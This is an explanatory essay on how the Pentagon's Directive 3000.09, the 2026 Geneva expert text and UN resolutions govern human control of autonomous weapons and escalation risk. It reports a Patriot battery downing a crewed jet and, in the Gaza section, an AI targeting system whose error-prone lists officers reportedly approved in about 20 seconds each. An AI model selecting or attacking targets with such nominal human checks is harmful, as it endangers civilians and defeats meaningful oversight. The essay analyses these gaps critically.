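Rules on human control apply when a military designs a weapon, approves it and trains its crew, whereas an incident channel helps only after the weapon has fired. The United States has had such rules since 2012 in a Pentagon directive, and 128 countries are working on an international version in Geneva. Both texts are mainly meant to ensure lawful targeting and protect civilians. Some of their provisions would also reduce the risk of unintended escalation, but neither text covers software that only advises commanders.

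### The Pentagon's standard

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. The directive does not require a human in the loop, so an officer who sends an autonomous vessel to patrol a strait under suitable orders may have exercised enough judgment for every shot it fires that day.

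The directive's 2023 revision again left "appropriate" undefined, as the Arms Control Association noted, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity. According to CNAS (2023), the phrase has been central to the American position at the UN, so changing it would have been very significant.

Some vagueness is justified because the time available for a decision varies so much. A crew defending a ship against a missile has seconds, while officers planning to board a cargo ship have days. A fixed rule would be either impossible for the crew to follow or too weak for the officers. But an undefined standard gives no basis for finding that anyone failed to meet it. If a Patriot crew with one minute to decide and no second source of information was exercising an appropriate level of judgment, it is hard to say what level would be inappropriate.

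Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials, twice. Before formal development, the approval comes from the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition takes the research chief's place. Among other things, they have to verify that:

- the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator;
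- testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures;
- trained operators can understand its display and switch its functions off;
- lawyers have reviewed it.

A substantial change to the software, the mission or the intended surroundings requires a new review.

The review therefore places some of the human judgment months or years before the weapon fires, when people have time to gather evidence. This is a sensible way to find a permanent fault, such as a missile profile so broad that it also fits a descending jet, but it is less useful for finding faults that appear only in rare situations. Reviewers could have prevented the patrol vessel in the opening example from firing on the frigate only if someone had thought to test it near fishing boats.

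The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The general requirements for testing and human judgment still apply, but a waiver is most likely in a crisis, when a new weapon is also most likely to encounter a nervous rival's forces.

The provisions described here date from January 2023. The directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress and may have done so since. A law passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days.

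### Failures and unintended engagements

The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The Patriot battery's downing of Nathan White's jet in 2003 would count, as would the patrol vessel's shot at the frigate. The definition fits the Vincennes less well, because its captain meant to hit the aircraft but misidentified it.

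The US directive requires designers to reduce the chance and consequences of failures, including those caused by software errors, jamming, decoys, human mistakes and unforeseen situations. The goal is an "acceptable" level of unintended engagements, which the directive says does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never firing.

A failure rate that is acceptable for one weapon may be too high for a fleet that operates near a nuclear-armed rival. Suppose a patrol vessel wrongly opens fire in one of every 10,000 close encounters and has 50 such encounters a year. A reviewer who considers only one vessel will expect one mistaken shooting in 200 years, but a navy with 200 of these vessels should expect one every year. The US directive does not mention escalation or tell reviewers to do this calculation.

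Testers have to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". That could include two vessels that keep returning each other's fire, although testers would have to guess how the rival's vessel is programmed.

Other provisions address failures that have already happened. One requires the display to give clear feedback on the system's status, which might have prevented the loss of White's jet.

### The exemption for supervised defence

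Autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks don't need the senior review, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire at materiel (equipment) rather than people. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The operator must be able to stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage.

The exemption makes sense for missile defence, where nobody could approve each shot in time and a successful shot kills no one. But Patriot, a weapon of this type, killed three men inside aircraft in 2003. The Pentagon's military dictionary has long counted ships and aircraft as materiel, with or without a crew. A supervised patrol vessel designed to fire on a frigate in self-defence might therefore be exempt from senior review, though the ordinary rules for buying weapons would still apply.

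The Pentagon could limit the exemption to weapons meant only for uncrewed targets such as missiles and drones. Missile defence would stay fast, and senior officials would have to examine any vessel designed to fire on a crewed ship. This limit would not have prevented the loss of the British Tornado, because Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile.

The directive also does not cover cyber tools, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon system. It does not apply to a chatbot that misidentifies a ship's cargo, even if troops are about to board the ship because of that error.

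### Anthropic's refusal

In February 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, partly over autonomous weapons. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models in all lawful scenarios. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with the company, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

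Anthropic refused to allow some uses of its AI, including fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might be important for national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. A Pentagon spokesman replied that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. But the department insisted on a contract that allowed every lawful use.

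Both statements could be true. US law does not ban fully autonomous weapons, and the directive lets three officials approve one. A contract allowing all lawful uses would therefore have let the Pentagon run such a weapon on Claude if it changed its mind. The two sides disagreed over who could rule that out in advance.

A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have affected how the military was already using Claude. According to the Wall Street Journal, the American command for the Middle East used it in the attack on Iran to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Officials expected replacing Claude to take six months, and the Pentagon had reached agreements with OpenAI and xAI for classified work.

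### What the experts agreed in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, each in its own protocol. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

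The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its text on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result at a meeting a few days later, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is and affirms that the laws of war apply to it. It includes prohibitions, a requirement for "control and human judgment", measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility.

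The description depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. On the day of adoption, In den Bosch explained that a weapon falls outside the description if people have chosen a particular formation for it to attack. It falls inside if they specify only a class of targets and the weapon selects from among them. A vessel sent against one identified frigate would fall outside, while one told to attack any warship that turns towards it would fall inside. The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction.

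This is an achievement because the United States, Russia and China all joined the consensus. Negotiators of an agreement on encounters at sea could borrow the description instead of spending years drafting their own.

They could borrow less from the requirement for human control. Earlier drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Greece's delegate at the United Nations preferred that word order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Italy's delegate said humans may exercise it indirectly. Türkiye said for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. On that reading, a patrol vessel could operate alone for a week under orders a human gave at the start.

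The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from December 2025, contained more specific measures. States were to:

- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out on its own;
- make sure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention;
- make sure that somebody can deactivate it in time, or that it can deactivate or destroy itself;
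- reduce automation bias as far as possible.

The drafters intended these measures mainly to protect civilians, but several would also protect a rival's sailors. A limit on the number of attacks, for example, works much like the cap that kept the exchange between the two gunboats from growing.

The final text is weaker than some of the drafts. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts. The text lost its references to design and development, to ethics, and to weapons being predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. France said the text still lacked, among other things, limits on a weapon changing its own mission, and Panama regretted the lack of guidance on applying human control in practice.

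Losing predictability can also make unintended escalation harder to prevent. An operator ashore can't recognise that a vessel is misbehaving without knowing how it normally behaves, and a government can't honestly tell a rival what its vessels will do if it doesn't know.

### Two more years

Before the review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Early on 21 November, after a night spent arguing over a few words, the conference instead gave the experts a mandate to elaborate an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". In 2028 the experts are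 to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews.

That is still more than the previous review conference achieved in 2021, when governments agreed only to spend ten days the following year considering proposals (Human Rights Watch, *Killer Robots*, 2021). They now have an agreed text and a deadline, though any one government can still prevent the text from becoming a treaty.

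The main positions are further apart than the consensus suggests:

- **Supporters of a treaty.** More than 95 countries spoke in favour at the conference, by the count of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Austria had argued in September that another round of discussion would settle nothing and that humans must always remain in control. The Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people.
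- **The United States.** It praised the agreed text but said the experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies. It also proposed that states voluntarily share how they apply that law, which it called a "confidence building and transparency measure".
- **Russia.** It considers existing law fully applicable and sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. It calls human control important but wants each state to choose the form.
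- **China.** It supports developing rules by consensus and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed it among the countries that wanted a ban, but only on use, which would leave it free to develop and build the weapons.
- **Israel.** Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons* names it with the United States and Russia as an opponent of binding rules. In earlier rounds, its delegates argued that existing law was enough.

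Under the Russian position, each state would choose its own form of human control, which would make a promise of such control almost useless to a rival. An American captain who met a Russian vessel would know only that its form of control satisfied Moscow. The Chinese position has a similar weakness. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* finds that China's commitment to human control leaves "ample room for interpretation".

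The American proposal is modest, but it is the one most directly aimed at reducing misunderstanding, and governments could try it without first signing a treaty. They could start by describing what happens when a vessel loses its radio link, though they might not describe their practice honestly.

Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the consensus-based talks, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty could help civilians even without the major military powers, because a widely accepted ban can put pressure on countries that never join. It would do much less to prevent escalation between American and Chinese patrol vessels, since it would not bind either country's captains.

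### Votes and voluntary pledges

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote. Its resolution 80/57, adopted in 2025, lists the escalation of conflicts among the dangers of autonomous weapons. In it, the assembly asked the Geneva experts to complete their text "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee, the assembly's disarmament committee, backed a call to negotiate, according to Anews. The vote a year earlier had the support of 156 states, a result that Stop Killer Robots (2025) welcomed. These resolutions are not binding, but a similar majority could start treaty talks in the assembly.

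The United States launched a non-binding Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI in February 2023. By the end of 2024, 58 countries had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not Russia or China. The signatories promise senior oversight, training that reduces automation bias, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but the declaration provides for no inspections. It covers military AI in general, including the kind of chatbot that produced the false report on the Chinese ship. The United States had already endorsed the declaration when that report went out.

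A series of summits called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) has produced similar pledges. About 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the 2024 summit in Seoul, though China did not. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed the final declaration, and the United States and China did not. Support for voluntary rules has therefore shrunk among the countries whose forces are most likely to meet at sea.

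### Safe for civilians, dangerous between rivals

A rule can protect civilians well without reducing the risk of escalation. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. It reasons that these targets remain military, while the status of others can change. For example, an army may borrow a civilian bus to move soldiers and return it before the weapon strikes.

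The Red Cross rule helps protect civilians such as bus passengers, but it allows attacks on warships and radars, which are among the targets whose loss would most alarm a rival. An autonomous weapon could follow the rule while destroying the radars that warn a nuclear power of a missile attack. A rule against escalation would need a second list, of targets that only a human could decide to attack, such as crewed ships and warning radars. One instrument could contain both lists, since they don't conflict.

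The laws of war also apply mainly once an armed conflict exists. Until the patrol vessel fires, its country and the frigate's are at peace, and the UN Charter governs whether either may use force. Human Rights Watch reports that the final Geneva text refers only to the laws of war, while earlier versions referred to international law in general.

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) discusses a related gap, which arises when a state honestly but wrongly believes it is under attack and uses force in self-defence. Lawyers disagree about whether such a mistake excuses the state, and the disagreement matters more if the belief came from software that nobody had time to check.

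### Twenty seconds per target

The reports from Gaza are a hard test for any definition of human control. In 2023 and 2024, +972 and Local Call reported, from anonymous Israeli intelligence sources, that the Israeli military used AI systems to list people and buildings to bomb. One source said officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for a system called Lavender. He said he spent about 20 seconds on each person it had marked, mainly to check that the target was male. The sources also said that Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases.

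The Israeli military denied this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that its information systems were only tools for analysts. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to independently verify that each target was lawful. The sources are anonymous and the military's targeting records are secret, so outsiders can't establish how long a typical check took.

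If the reports are accurate, the officers were short of time because of their superiors' decisions. Unlike a missile's flight time, the number of targets approved in a day is up to commanders. Another source said that the target staff went from producing 50 targets a year to 100 a day. At ten minutes each, 100 targets take about 17 hours to check, which three officers could do in one shift. Amoroso and colleagues call the shortage of time induced, and they cite a source who said the staff felt judged by how many targets they produced.

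The officers also had reasons not to refuse. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who overrides the machine takes the blame if the override turns out to be a mistake, while one who accepts its advice can blame the machine.

The table applies four definitions of human control to the reported practice. The US directive doesn't bind Israel and is included only for comparison.

| Definition | What the person needs | An approval after 20 seconds |
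|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A chance to approve or refuse | Passes |
| US directive | An "appropriate" level of judgment over the weapon | Not covered, since a program that lists targets is not a weapon |
| Geneva text of 2026 | Control and judgment that ensure compliance with the laws of war | Probably not covered, since a person approves each attack |
| Amoroso and colleagues | A real ability to catch the machine's errors | Fails |

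The practice falls outside the Geneva text because an officer approves each target. If a machine selected and attacked the same people by itself, it would be a lethal autonomous weapon, and the text's requirements would apply. With an officer spending 20 seconds on each name, it counts as decision support. The general laws of war still apply, but a military could avoid the text's requirements with very little human judgment.

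The simpler definition has the advantage that an approval is easy to record, whereas people can dispute what counts as "enough" time or information. A minimum of five minutes per target, for example, would be easy to write down, but an officer could spend four of those minutes waiting instead of assessing the target.

Amoroso and colleagues recommend better displays, clear responsibility within the chain of command, and training against automation bias. A military could check whether these measures work by measuring how many errors its officers catch. Suppose a machine produces a list of 1,000 names, of which 100 are wrong. Supervisors secretly add 50 more names they know to be wrong, and will remove them before any strike. If the officers reject only five of the 50, they are probably catching about 10% of the machine's errors too, so about 90 of the original 100 will get through. If they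 reject 40, about 20 will get through. The supervisors also have to count how many correct names the officers reject, because otherwise an officer could pass the test by rejecting every name.

If a rule required officers to catch, for instance, 80% of planted errors, they would need time, information and the power to refuse, and the rule would not have to define any of these. Officers who have 20 seconds for each name, or who fear for their careers when they say no, will not reach 80%. A navy could run the same test in a simulator for the officers who supervise its patrol vessels, and the planted errors should include frigates turning to avoid fishing boats.
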